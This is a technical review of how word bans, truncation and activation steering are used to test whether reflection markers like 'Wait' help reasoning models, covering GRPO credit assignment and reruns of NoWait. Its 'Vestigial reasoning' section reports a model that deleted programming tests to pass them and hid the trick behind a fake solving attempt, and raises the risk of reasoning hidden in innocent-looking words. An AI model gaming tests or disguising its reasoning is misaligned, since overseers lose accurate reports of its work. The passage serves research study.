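# Confounds in Token-Suppression and Truncation Experiments on Reasoning Models

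## Reasoning tokens, and what it means for a habit to work

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought, or trace, before its answer. Most of a trace is working, such as equations, sums and cases ruled out. The rest includes words that calculate nothing, such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively". Researchers treat these words as reflection markers because they often open a re-check or a change of approach. They can be very frequent. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted 36 uses of "wait" in a single solution by the open model OLMo-3.

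Researchers want to know whether this habit helps models reach correct answers. Some use token suppression, which makes chosen words impossible or unlikely during generation. Others use truncation, which cuts the trace off at some point and makes the model answer from what is left. A drop in accuracy suggests that the missing text helped, and no drop suggests that it didn't. Either conclusion can be wrong, because the intervention also changes other things that affect accuracy, called confounds. These are easier to spot if you know roughly how a model produces text.

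### One token at a time

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model takes the prompt and everything it has written so far, picks one token from its vocabulary, and appends it to the text (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026). Each token becomes part of the model's input, so changing one token changes the input to every later step.

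If a school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 9 pencils, how many are left? For this invented question, a model might write the following trace.

> 7 times 12 is 74. Taking away 9 leaves 65. Wait, 7 times 12 is 84. Taking away 9 leaves 75. The answer is 75.

Consider the moment just after "leaves 65." The model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities:

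$$P(a)=\frac{\exp(\ell_a/T)}{\sum_b \exp(\ell_b/T)}$$

Here $\ell_a$ is the logit of token $a$, the sum runs over all tokens, and $T$ is the temperature, which the user sets. Suppose there are only three tokens: "The" (on the way to "The answer is 65") with logit 2, "Wait" with logit 1 and "Hmm" with logit 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The program then samples one token, which means drawing it at random with these probabilities. About one run in four continues with "Wait", as in the trace above, and two in three go straight to the wrong answer. Because runs differ, researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt is correct, estimated by averaging over many attempts.

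Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. At 0.5, the same logits give "The" a probability of 86.7% and "Wait" 11.7%. When "Wait" is the most likely token, a lower temperature makes it more frequent. Kou and colleagues sampled a version of OLMo-3 trained with reinforcement learning and found about 12.7 uses of "wait" per thousand tokens at temperature 1.0, but 76.5 at 0.6. At the lower temperature, 29.1% of its responses also reached the length limit. A marker's frequency therefore depends on the sampling settings as well as the model.

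### Banning, cutting and inserting

An experimenter can ban "Wait" by setting its logit to minus infinity at every step. (Subtracting a large number instead only makes the word rare.) In the pencil example, the other two tokens then share all the probability, so "The" rises to 88.1% and "Hmm" to 11.9%. Most runs now end at 65, but some begin with "Hmm" and may still find the mistake.

The experimenter cuts the trace after "leaves 65.", appends "The answer is" and lets the model fill in a number, which will probably be 65. If the cut came one sentence later, after "7 times 12 is 84.", the model would probably write 75. The earlier cut removes both the marker and the corrected multiplication, so the wrong answer alone does not show which of them the model needed.

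Insertion works in the opposite direction. The experimenter interrupts the model just before it writes "The answer is 65", inserts "Wait,", and lets it continue. If the model then recomputes the product and reaches 75, the word helped in that run. But the experimenter chose when to insert it, and the same word after a correct "leaves 75." might do nothing or might start a needless search for a mistake.

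### How reward can strengthen a useless word

The usual training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does not score individual words for usefulness. The model samples solutions to problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. In a widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of traces for the same question, and each trace gets an advantage. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage as the trace's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation (plus a tiny constant that prevents division by zero). This advantage multiplies the update for every token in the trace.

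Mishra and colleagues prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, every token in a trace receives the same credit, whether it belongs to the decisive step, the preamble or the filler. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports the consequence in training runs, where incorrect tokens in correct traces frequently received positive credit and correct tokens in failed traces received negative credit.

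Four traces are enough to show how a word can get credit even if it does nothing. Suppose they all answer the same question and are identical up to the point where the model either writes "Wait" or continues without it. Suppose also that "Wait" has no effect on what follows.

| Trace | Contains "Wait" | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
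| 3 | yes | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | no | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

The logit of "Wait" at that point changes by the learning rate times the summed advantages of the traces that contain it, divided by the group size. Here that is (1 + 1 − 1)/4, or +0.25, times the learning rate. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equivalent rule, in which a behaviour gains weight in proportion to the share of traces that contain it times the mean advantage of those traces (3/4 × 1/3 = 0.25). The model will write "Wait" slightly more often, although the word contributed nothing.

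The push in this one group, however, is due to chance. If "Wait" is idle, the one trace without it is as likely to be correct as wrong. Had it been correct, the push would have been (1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.25. Over many groups the pushes cancel. The general result follows from an identity in Mishra and colleagues' derivation, that subtracting any amount that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged. For an idle word, the expected reward does not depend on whether the word is chosen, so the average push is zero.

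Shared credit alone, then, does not steadily promote useless words. Something else must promote them, and there are at least two candidates. One is random drift, which can occur because training uses a finite number of groups and chance effects need not cancel exactly. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits a token's update into a part due to that token and a part due to all the others in the trace. In long traces the second part can vary far more than the first, so the update for a word with little influence is mostly noise.

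The other candidate is good company. Imagine that a model sometimes begins by listing the given quantities, that this does help, and that "Wait" happens to be more common after such a beginning. Reward strengthens the beginning, and the word becomes more frequent with it, though nothing favours "Wait" at the point where the model chooses it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this process a formula borrowed from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. For a trait that can be read off the text itself, it is

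$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

where $s$ measures how much of the trait a response contains, $\omega$ is the factor by which one training step multiplies that response's probability, and $\Delta T$ is the change in the trait's average level. The trait rises whenever the responses that gain probability tend to contain it. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible responses to each, the researchers made reward depend on a hidden quality and gave some responses a trait that was merely correlated with that quality. Over 2,000 GRPO updates the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

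The test on a small language model is weaker evidence about useless traits. The model answered arithmetic questions that had four options and came with a hint. When the training hints were right at least half the time, it learned to follow almost every wrong hint as well. But following a hint that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so the trait earned reward during training.

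An idle word also goes unpenalized for long stretches of training. When every trace in a group succeeds, or every trace fails, the advantages are zero and the group produces no update. In the middle and late stages of the runs that *EP-GRPO* examined, more than half of all tokens belonged to such groups. Researchers can divide credit more finely, for example by sampling continuations from several points in a trace to see where the chance of success changes, but this takes a lot of compute. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens, and when token use was equal, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way ended 14.3 percentage points below one trained with ordinary GRPO.

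### Skinner's pigeons

The word "superstition" for a habit of this sort comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*. Skinner put hungry pigeons in a cage where a clock presented food at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting them. One turned counter-clockwise about the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner thought that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, tended to repeat it, and so was more likely to be doing it when food came again. He called the result "a sort of superstition". After the food stopped, one bird hopped from side to side more than 10,000 times before the habit faded.

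Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated Skinner's procedure and recorded what the birds did in each second between feedings. They found two kinds of behaviour. Turning, wing-flapping and similar activities came mostly soon after food, so the next feeding rarely followed them directly. Towards the end of the interval, the birds settled into a different behaviour, nearly always pecking at the wall that held the food opening. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening, and food followed this behaviour more often than any other. On Skinner's account it should have grown stronger, but it stopped abruptly and pecking replaced it.

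Food makes pigeons peck anyway. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that accidental reward alone could not explain the pattern, but they also thought simple Pavlovian conditioning was inadequate, partly because one bird's final response was to keep its head in the opening until the feeding schedule changed. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) later treated the two accounts as rival hypotheses. Skinner stood by his result, writing in *Upon Further Reflection*, "I am quite sure of my original observation." The dispute, however, was more about what caused the rituals than whether they existed.

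The reanalysis is at least as instructive for reasoning models as the original. A habit that appears under reward may come largely from behaviours the learner already had. Observing the habit also does not show whether it helps produce the reward. When Staddon and Simmelhag made food depend on a peck, the birds' pattern of behaviour hardly changed.

Skinner's birds were fed on a timer whatever they did, whereas a verifier's reward depends on the model's answer, so training with random rewards is a closer parallel. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a case in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. One explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of updates, amplifies responses the model was already likely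 to give. Another is that the model had seen the test problems before. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over the clipping explanation, including experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent gain. The cause is still unsettled, but under either of these explanations the model learned nothing new from the random rewards, which brought out what it had already learned, much as the food brought out the birds' pecking.

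### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to whole stretches of a trace. It argues that reinforcement learning reinforces patterns in the sampled traces that scored well, even if those patterns did not cause the success. If the model later learns to produce the answer without that text, the text stays because leaving it out earns no extra reward. Part of the post's evidence is an experiment in which a model trained to judge loan applications gave mostly the same verdicts without its reasoning.

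The post also interprets an OpenAI experiment in which a model could pass programming tests by deleting them. When training penalised any mention of this trick, the model wrote what looked like a long attempt to solve the problem, then deleted the tests anyway. The post suggests that this attempt is left over from a time when the model really did try to solve the problem, but says this is speculation. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) gives the general idea some support, because it found that after reinforcement learning on code, mathematics and logic tasks, models kept their performance when the experimenters removed the reasoning tokens.

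The argument explains why useless text persists better than why it grows. On average, training makes a useless word neither more nor less likely, so nothing systematically removes it. The word becomes more common only by chance or by appearing alongside useful text.

A commenter on the post doubted that such text would survive if training used a length penalty and purely outcome-based rewards, and the inputs resembled those in training. The length penalty matters most. Suppose all four traces in a group are correct, but two are 100 tokens long and two are 110 because of idle remarks. Without a penalty, all four advantages are zero. With a penalty of 0.001 per token, the rewards become 0.90 and 0.89. The mean is 0.895 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 for the shorter traces and −1 for the longer ones, as large as those between right and wrong answers in the earlier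 table. Training can therefore discourage idle remarks even when every answer is right.

The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably fix the problem, but advised against it because a model under pressure to be brief might learn to hide reasoning in innocent-looking words. The commenter noted that some models, including DeepSeek's R1, were trained without a length penalty, so the objection does not apply to them. Other recipes penalise more than length. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts reflection markers by keyword and penalises them according to the problem's difficulty, with a separate penalty on length. Both kinds of penalty discourage useless words, but they also discourage re-checks that help by less than the penalty takes away. A re-check that survives training may be useful enough to outweigh the penalty, or the penalty may have been too small to remove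 it.

### Two questions, three kinds of habit

Much of the confusion about "Wait" comes from running two questions together: whether the habit helps, and whether reward put it there.

A functional habit is a recurring pattern whose removal lowers accuracy, or whose presence raises it, with everything else held equal. A superstitious habit does not help, and reward strengthened it only because it occurred in successful traces. An inherited habit is one the model copied from training text, whether or not it helps and whether or not reward later strengthened it.

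The last category overlaps with the other two. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do nearly as well as the version trained with reinforcement learning if the experimenter supplies just two tokens to open each response. That pattern is inherited and functional. A model may also have copied "Wait" from text where the word served a purpose, and keep writing it where it no longer does. If reward never strengthened the word, it is useless but not superstitious. This is a real possibility, because Kou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning almost never introduces "wait" to a model whose base lacks it.

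Suppression and truncation experiments test only whether the habit helps. If accuracy holds steady without "Wait", reward may have reinforced the word by coincidence, the model may have kept it from before reinforcement learning, or the word may have helped earlier in training. Accuracy would be the same in all three cases, so finding out what reward did requires following the model through training.

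### The quantity an experiment should measure

For a given model and set of questions, let $Y(1)$ be 1 if an attempt is correct with the habit present and 0 if it is wrong, and let $Y(0)$ be the same for an attempt without the habit. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$$

with all else equal. "All else" means the question, the text before the point where the habit would occur, the sampling settings and the tokens available. The text after that point must be free to differ, because a marker can only help through what the model writes next.

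Merely comparing traces that contain "Wait" with traces that do not gives a different number. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones, and "Wait" makes no difference to either. Suppose it writes the word on 20% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones. With 100 questions of each kind, the traces containing "Wait" are right 50% of the time and the others 80%. The word looks as if it costs 30 points, and its true effect is zero. An intervention breaks this link with difficulty, which is the reason for intervening at all, but real experiments still depart from the ideal in several ways:

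- A ban on one word can leave the re-check in place, because the model may open it with another.
- Any of the three interventions can create an off-distribution context, a prefix that the model would rarely or never have produced by itself, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone.
- A cut removes calculations along with markers and forces an answer at a moment the model did not choose.
- Traces with and without the habit usually differ in length, so one side of the comparison spends more tokens than the other.
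- An intervention can alter how much answers vary between attempts, which may move pass@1 one way and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, another way.
- A benchmark with few questions, or one on which the model already scores near the maximum, can hide a real difference.
- An effect in a model fine-tuned on another model's traces may be absent in one trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

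## What banning a word removes and what remains

In the pencil example, banning "Wait" meant changing one score. A real model has several tokens for the word and many other ways to start a re-check, so an experimenter has to choose a list of words, find the tokens that spell them, and lower those tokens' scores at every step. Published bans differ in all of these choices.

### From a word list to a mask

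Several later teams have rerun NoWait, a method Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. To build its word list, the original team ran the open reasoning model QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems for strong high-school students. They split the traces at blank lines and selected the most frequent words. They report selecting 15, but the printed list has 17.

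Of the banned words, "wait", "hmm", "oh" and "ah" are interjections. "Alternatively", "alternative", "another", "other" and "maybe" can introduce a second approach, and "check", "double-check", "verify" and "again" can introduce a re-check. The remaining words are "but", "however", "now" and "any". Mathematical prose uses many of the banned words for routine work, as in "now substitute 3", "for any integer" or "the other root", so the ban also changes how the model can phrase steps unrelated to reflection.

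The next step is to turn words into tokens. A vocabulary may hold "wait", "Wait", "WAIT" and a version with a leading space as four separate entries. Wang and colleagues searched each model's vocabulary for every token that contains a listed word, then removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh". This filter matters because "know" contains "now", "many" contains "any" and "distribution" contains "but". Two teams that start from the same 17 words can ban different tokens if they filter the matches differently.

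*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng, 2026) blocks only the last token of words that take more than one. If "Alternatively" is split into three tokens, the model can write the first two but not the third. By then it has written most of the word and has to finish it some other way, perhaps as "Alternative".

The program then masks the blocked tokens by lowering their logits. NoWait uses a large negative number where the pencil example used minus infinity. If $B$ is the set of blocked tokens and $p(B)$ their total probability before the ban, every other token $v$ gets

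$$\tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)}{1-p(B)}$$

Banning "Wait" multiplies the probability of every other token by the same factor. If "Wait" had a probability of 1%, that factor is 1.01 and almost nothing changes, but the effect is large where "Wait" was the most likely token. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, looked at 492 places where a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, had written "wait", and found that the word's average probability there was 0.88. At that value, a ban multiplies the probability of every other token by about 8.3, so a continuation that had a 3% chance now has 25%.

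A ban also removes the word's effect on the text that follows it. When Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. Each use makes further uses more likely, so preventing the first one may explain part of the reduction in length.

### What NoWait found

Wang and colleagues tested three text models trained with reinforcement learning: QwQ-32B, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3-32B. They ran each benchmark five times. The table gives accuracy in per cent without and with the ban, then the change in token count. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME.

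| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.25 → 95.50 (−30%) | 73.33 → 71.33 (−16%) | 66.67 → 68.00 (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.00 → 96.00 (−28%) | 70.00 → 69.33 (−26%) | 59.33 → 62.67 (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.50 → 96.67 (−13%) | 81.33 → 83.33 (−16%) | 66.67 → 64.44 (−14%) |

Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, never by much more than two points. (Wang and colleagues report the last drop as 2.67 points, which does not match the two scores beside it.) On AIME, five runs of 30 questions give 150 answers, so a two-point change is a difference of three answers. For these models and benchmarks, the ban clearly shortened the reasoning and had no consistent effect on accuracy, although distilled models in the same study lost more accuracy on hard problems.

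The results on images were worse. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking and QvQ-72B-Preview, two models that reason about pictures, lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks, mostly by 0.1 to 2.6 points. On EMMA-mini, however, Kimi-VL fell from 34.75% to 27.50% and QvQ from 32.00% to 28.00%. Kimi-VL's reasoning on this benchmark shrank by 60%, the largest cut in the study, and it answered about a fifth fewer questions correctly. This drop is hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that NoWait shortens reasoning without compromising the model's usefulness.

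### Other teams, other results

Ding and colleagues used a shorter list on their 1.5-billion-parameter model: "okay", "maybe", "hold on", "hmm", "wait", "but", "however" and "alternatively". They report that responses became 30.6% shorter while the average score over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 43.9 to 44.0. OlympiadBench rose by 0.8 points and AMC by 1.8, but the other four benchmarks fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points each. The printed averages do not match the individual scores, whose unweighted mean fell from 41.5 to 40.9, a small loss rather than a small gain.

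Later reruns found larger losses. In *ThinkBrake*, Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) banned eight words on six models: four from the Qwen3 family, a 7-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model and Phi-4-reasoning. Their list kept "check" and "verify" but dropped "now", "any" and "other". Average accuracy over six mathematics and science benchmarks fell by 2.4 to 5.5 points, depending on the model. No model lost more than 2.1 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but every model lost between 9.5 and 12.5 points on AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B fell from 68.3% to 56.7% on AIME 2025, whereas Wang and colleagues had found a loss of about two points for the same model from nearly the same starting level.

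Those AIME losses may be less reliable than reported. Song and colleagues describe their AIME results as averages over 32 runs, yet every AIME score they print for NoWait is an exact multiple of 1/30, as it would be after a single run through 30 questions. A score from one such run could easily be off by several points, but chance is less likely to have lowered all six models' scores by about the same amount.

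In *When Is Thinking Enough?*, Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026) reran NoWait on three Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, with three runs each. Of the 15 scores, 13 fell and two stayed the same. Overall accuracy dropped by 2.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, 1.2 for the 14-billion and 1.4 for the 32-billion, while token use fell by 20 to 26%.

The length of the word list does not explain the disagreement over Qwen3-32B on AIME 2025, since the longer list did less damage there. The maximum reasoning length probably does not explain it either. Song and colleagues mostly allowed 16,384 tokens, half of what Wang and colleagues allowed, but a tighter limit should favour the shorter traces that a ban produces. The teams also had different stakes in the outcome, since Wang and colleagues were proposing NoWait and the other two teams were proposing competitors to it. On this evidence, banning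 the words lowers accuracy only slightly on easy questions and may lower it by several points on hard ones, but too many details differed between the studies to tell which ones matter.

### Checking without the marker

Even a clean result showing no loss would not settle whether checking helps, because the model may keep checking in other words, which is called substitution. With "Wait" and "Hmm" both banned, the pencil trace could continue "Let me multiply again: 7 times 12 is 84", and the model would still find the mistake.

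A little algebra shows how much it can hide. Suppose that a re-check, in the traces that contain one, raises the chance of a correct answer by $h$. Let $R_0$ be the share of traces with a re-check before the ban and $R_1$ the share afterwards. If the ban changes nothing else, accuracy falls by

$$A_0-A_1=(R_0-R_1)\,h$$

If re-checks raise accuracy by 20 points in the traces that contain them, and 60% of traces do, removing them all would lower overall accuracy by 12 points. If the ban only reduces that share to 57%, accuracy would fall by 0.6 points, and most experiments would report no effect.

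Wang and colleagues acknowledge that NoWait does not prevent self-reflection. In their example, Qwen3-32B solves an AMC problem under the ban, and it still discards a false root and checks its answer in both original equations. The unrestricted trace derives essentially the same algebra five times. So the ban removed repeated checks but left at least one in place. This is a single pair of traces, but it gives some reason to doubt the paper's conclusion that explicit self-reflection is inessential, because the successful trace under the ban contains some.

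Xiang and colleagues write that models can readily get round the ban by using other tokens, though they do not measure how often this happens. Song and colleagues' token counts may contain slight evidence of this. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the ban lengthened two models' reasoning by 9.0% and 14.6%, which would not happen if it simply deleted detours.

Yu and colleagues studied substitution directly. They tested two distilled models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: GSM8K, AIME 2024, and two broad collections of reasoning and knowledge questions, BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. Their list of banned words has 35 entries, or 31 different words ignoring repeats and capitalization. It shares only six words with NoWait's list, leaving out "but", "however" and "check". It includes "I", "we" and "let", which blocks phrases such as "let me check" and "I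 made a mistake" along with much ordinary prose.

They compared the hard ban described above with a prompt instruction to write in formal, objective language and avoid the listed expressions. With the ban, pass@1 rose in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark and fell in three.

Yu and colleagues then had another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, sort the responses by whether they contained checking before the answer, after it, both or neither. Many responses under the ban still contained checking, especially those from the larger model. In one response to a GSM8K problem about apple trees, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem, and replaced 170 with 350. The correction begins with "But", which NoWait would have blocked.

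The ban eliminated the listed words, but the instruction to avoid them sometimes didn't even reduce their use. On MMLU-Pro, "wait" became more frequent after the instruction. Yet on GSM8K, the instruction removed checking from many of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses, while the ban removed it from almost none. Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2% without suppression, 89.5% with the ban and 87.7% with the instruction. Accuracy therefore fell more with the method that reduced checking more, as one would expect if checking helps. But the instruction also changed the style of the whole response, so the comparison is only suggestive.

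The labels also have weaknesses, two of which could bias the measured rate of checking in opposite directions. The examples of checking in the judge's prompt nearly all open with "Wait" or "But", so the judge may overlook checks without a marker. The judge must also label incomplete responses "no reflection". Yu and colleagues stopped responses at 4,096 tokens, so a ban that helps more responses finish could by itself raise the measured rate of checking. Finally, the categories record only whether a response contains any checking, so a trace that went from ten re-checks to one would keep its label.

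Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers are surface cues and unreliable proxies for reflection, and their results support that. Steady accuracy under a word ban shows that the model doesn't need the word, but it may still need to check its reasoning.

### What happens before the word

Substitution is less surprising if the model is already about to revise its work before it writes "Wait". A mask blocks the word only at the point of output, so everything that made the word likely, including the doubtful calculation and the model's internal response to it, is still there at the next step.

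Researchers look for this internal response in the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that simple classifiers trained on activations were better than features of the text at predicting whether the next stretch of reasoning would revise an earlier step. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the classifiers caught at most 47% of these revisions, so a good part of the decision to revise was either not yet made or not detectable by the classifiers.

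Other experiments change the activations and observe the effect on the word. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines moments when a model proposes an answer partway through its trace. In every model tested, a word such as "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" came next at least half the time. The researchers identified a direction in the activations that corresponds to confidence and could change the probability of such a word by shifting the activations along it.

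Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, took a more detailed look at one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activations of a reasoning model and its base model into features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. For each of 32,768 features they estimated

$$m_j=M(x)-M(x\mid f_j=0)$$

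where $x$ is a trace cut just before "wait", $M(x)$ is the total probability of all spellings of the word at that point, and $f_j=0$ means that feature $j$ is switched off. A positive $m_j$ marks a feature that promotes the word and a negative one a feature that holds it back. They kept the 50 highest and the 50 lowest.

Many of the features that made "wait" more likely were active around "wait" and "but". The features that made it less likely were more varied. When Troitskii and colleagues added some of these to the activations on a problem about prime numbers, the model started again from an earlier step, expressed uncertainty or finished its answer. Starting again is a form of revision, so a feature that makes "wait" less likely can still lead the model to revise.

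They also tested four features on 100 problems from MATH-500, adding each feature for the first 100 tokens. The model solved 81 problems with no feature added. It solved 84, 81 and 79 with the three features that suppress "wait", and 61 with the one that promotes it. Strong steering of this kind often damages the text itself, and several promoting features made the model write "wait" over and over, so the drop to 61 does not show that more checking is harmful.

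A language model always computes its scores before the program draws a token, so some internal state precedes the word, but that state doesn't always determine whether the model re-checks. In the pencil example, "Wait" had a probability of 24.5%, and the random draw led from identical internal states to a re-check in one run and a wrong answer in the next. At the places Ding and colleagues examined, the average probability was 0.88, so chance usually played little part. Once the word is written, it also affects what follows, as their insertion experiment showed. A ban could therefore remove a real cause of checking at some positions and only a label for it at others.

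### Removing half of the behaviour

If the cause lies in the activations, an experimenter can intervene there without banning any words. *Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, reports such an experiment. It found that a change of course is determined in a model's activations before the model writes the interrupting word. Removing the internal signal responsible roughly halved the rate of backtracking but did not change accuracy. This held across several model families and on both mathematical and non-mathematical reasoning. The researchers conclude that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

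In one respect this is better evidence than a word ban provides, because the experiment targets the behaviour and reports how much of it disappeared. But half of it remained, and the remaining half may have been enough. Suppose that 10% of traces contain an error that a re-check can catch, that each re-check catches it with probability $c$, and that the re-checks succeed or fail independently. With $n$ of them, the chance of catching the error is

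$$1-(1-c)^n$$

For $c=0.5$, this is 99.6% with eight re-checks and 93.8% with four. Halving the re-checks therefore lowers overall accuracy by about 0.6 points, which an experiment could easily miss. Removing all of them would lower it by almost 10 points.

The half of the backtracking that was removed may also differ in kind from the half that remains. Some revisions may start from a vague internal signal and others from a plain contradiction in the text, such as two different values for the same quantity. Removing the signal would then remove mainly the first kind, and the second may be more useful. The result is still evidence against the idea that every act of backtracking helps. To show that backtracking as a whole does not improve accuracy, the researchers would need to remove nearly all of it, or remove it in steps and find that accuracy stays the same throughout.

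The same paper studies a single model more closely and describes a circuit of four parts. The base model already has a sensor, an evaluator that checks whether the reasoning is on a correct path, and a part that produces the interrupting word. Reinforcement learning adds a gate that combines the sensor with the evaluator. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a direction found in a base model's activations made the corresponding reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model itself. Both findings suggest that the habit of backtracking is largely inherited from the base model, with later training connecting parts that were already there. Neither finding shows whether backtracking helps.

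### Counting checks as well as words

The substitution formula requires comparing the accuracy change with $R_0-R_1$, the amount of checking that the ban removed. Few suppression studies report this amount, and the usual way of measuring it fails when words are suppressed.

Backtracking is usually measured by counting phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026), a study of whether models internally track if they are on the right path, classed a response as backtracking if it contained any of 13 phrases, including "wait", "hmm", "actually" and "I made a mistake". By this measure, 1,584 of 4,550 responses to AIME questions backtracked. Banning "wait" and "hmm" would lower the count whether or not the model checked its work less. The count can also be too high, since a response to a problem about waiting times would be included just for containing the word "waiting".

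*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) handles the problem more openly. Its researchers fixed their phrase list before running any intervention. They describe the count as a surface measure not yet validated against hand labels, and use it only to compare conditions. That restriction is sensible for most interventions, but it doesn't make the comparison valid when one condition bans words from the list, because the ban changes the link between the words and the behaviour.

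The lists vary a good deal. Kou and colleagues reran NoWait's list and Yu and colleagues' list on their own models, and also collected the lists that earlier teams had used for counting. DeepSeek's has ten words, including "mistake", "retry" and "evaluate". Another team used seven keywords, and one published lexicon for detecting self-doubt does not contain "wait".

A language model judging the whole trace can in principle recognise a re-check in any wording, but its instructions may direct it to look for particular words. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), the judge's rubric for mathematics problems lists "Wait", "But", "Hmm" and similar keywords as signs of backtracking, along with abrupt changes of method and corrections of earlier work. It excludes minor arithmetic corrections. In the pencil trace, the judge might therefore count the corrected multiplication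 as backtracking if "Wait" precedes it, but ignore it as a minor correction otherwise.

This kind of error can look like a real effect. Suppose 60% of traces contain a re-check both with and without the ban, and the judge recognises 95% of the re-checks that have a marker but only 70% of those that don't. The measured rate of re-checking will fall from 57% to 42%, even though only the wording has changed.

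So the experimenter needs to test the judge on both sorts of trace. People who don't know which condition a trace came from can label a sample from each, and the experimenter can report how often the judge agrees with them in each condition. A quicker test is to delete the markers from ordinary traces and see whether the judge changes its labels. Even an informal check can be useful. Troitskii and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to score whether their interventions had produced the intended kind of reasoning, then read some of the responses themselves and found that the model's scores were systematically too low.

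Experiments should also measure how much re-checking a ban removes from each trace, not just whether it removes any. The number of re-checks per trace would distinguish a model that checks once from one that checks ten times, and the share that change an intermediate answer would show how often re-checking has an effect. The position of the removed words also matters. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of "wait" by whether they come before or after the point where the probability of the answer jumps. The earlier uses tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while the later ones mostly double-check or restate a result the model has already reached. If a ban mostly removes uses after the jump, steady accuracy is weak evidence about whether the earlier uses matter.

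With these measurements, an experimenter can rearrange the earlier formula to estimate what a re-check is worth:

$$h=\frac{A_0-A_1}{R_0-R_1}$$

Dividing the loss in accuracy by the drop in checking measures the value of a re-check only if the ban affects accuracy solely through checking. A list that includes "now", "any", "I" or "let" is unlikely to meet that condition. On GSM8K, the ban used by Yu and colleagues lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.7 points, but almost none of its responses stopped checking. The formula would therefore divide a small loss by nearly zero and give each re-check an absurdly high value. Either the model checked less often within each response, which could not be recorded under the judge's categories, or the loss came from something other than checking.

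## Contexts the model would not have written itself

An intervention can lower accuracy just by leaving the model with unusual text to continue, even if it removes no useful checking. Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model on traces it sampled itself, so each part of a trace follows from choices the model was likely to make. Banning a word, pasting in a sentence or deleting a step creates an off-distribution context that the model has had little training in continuing.

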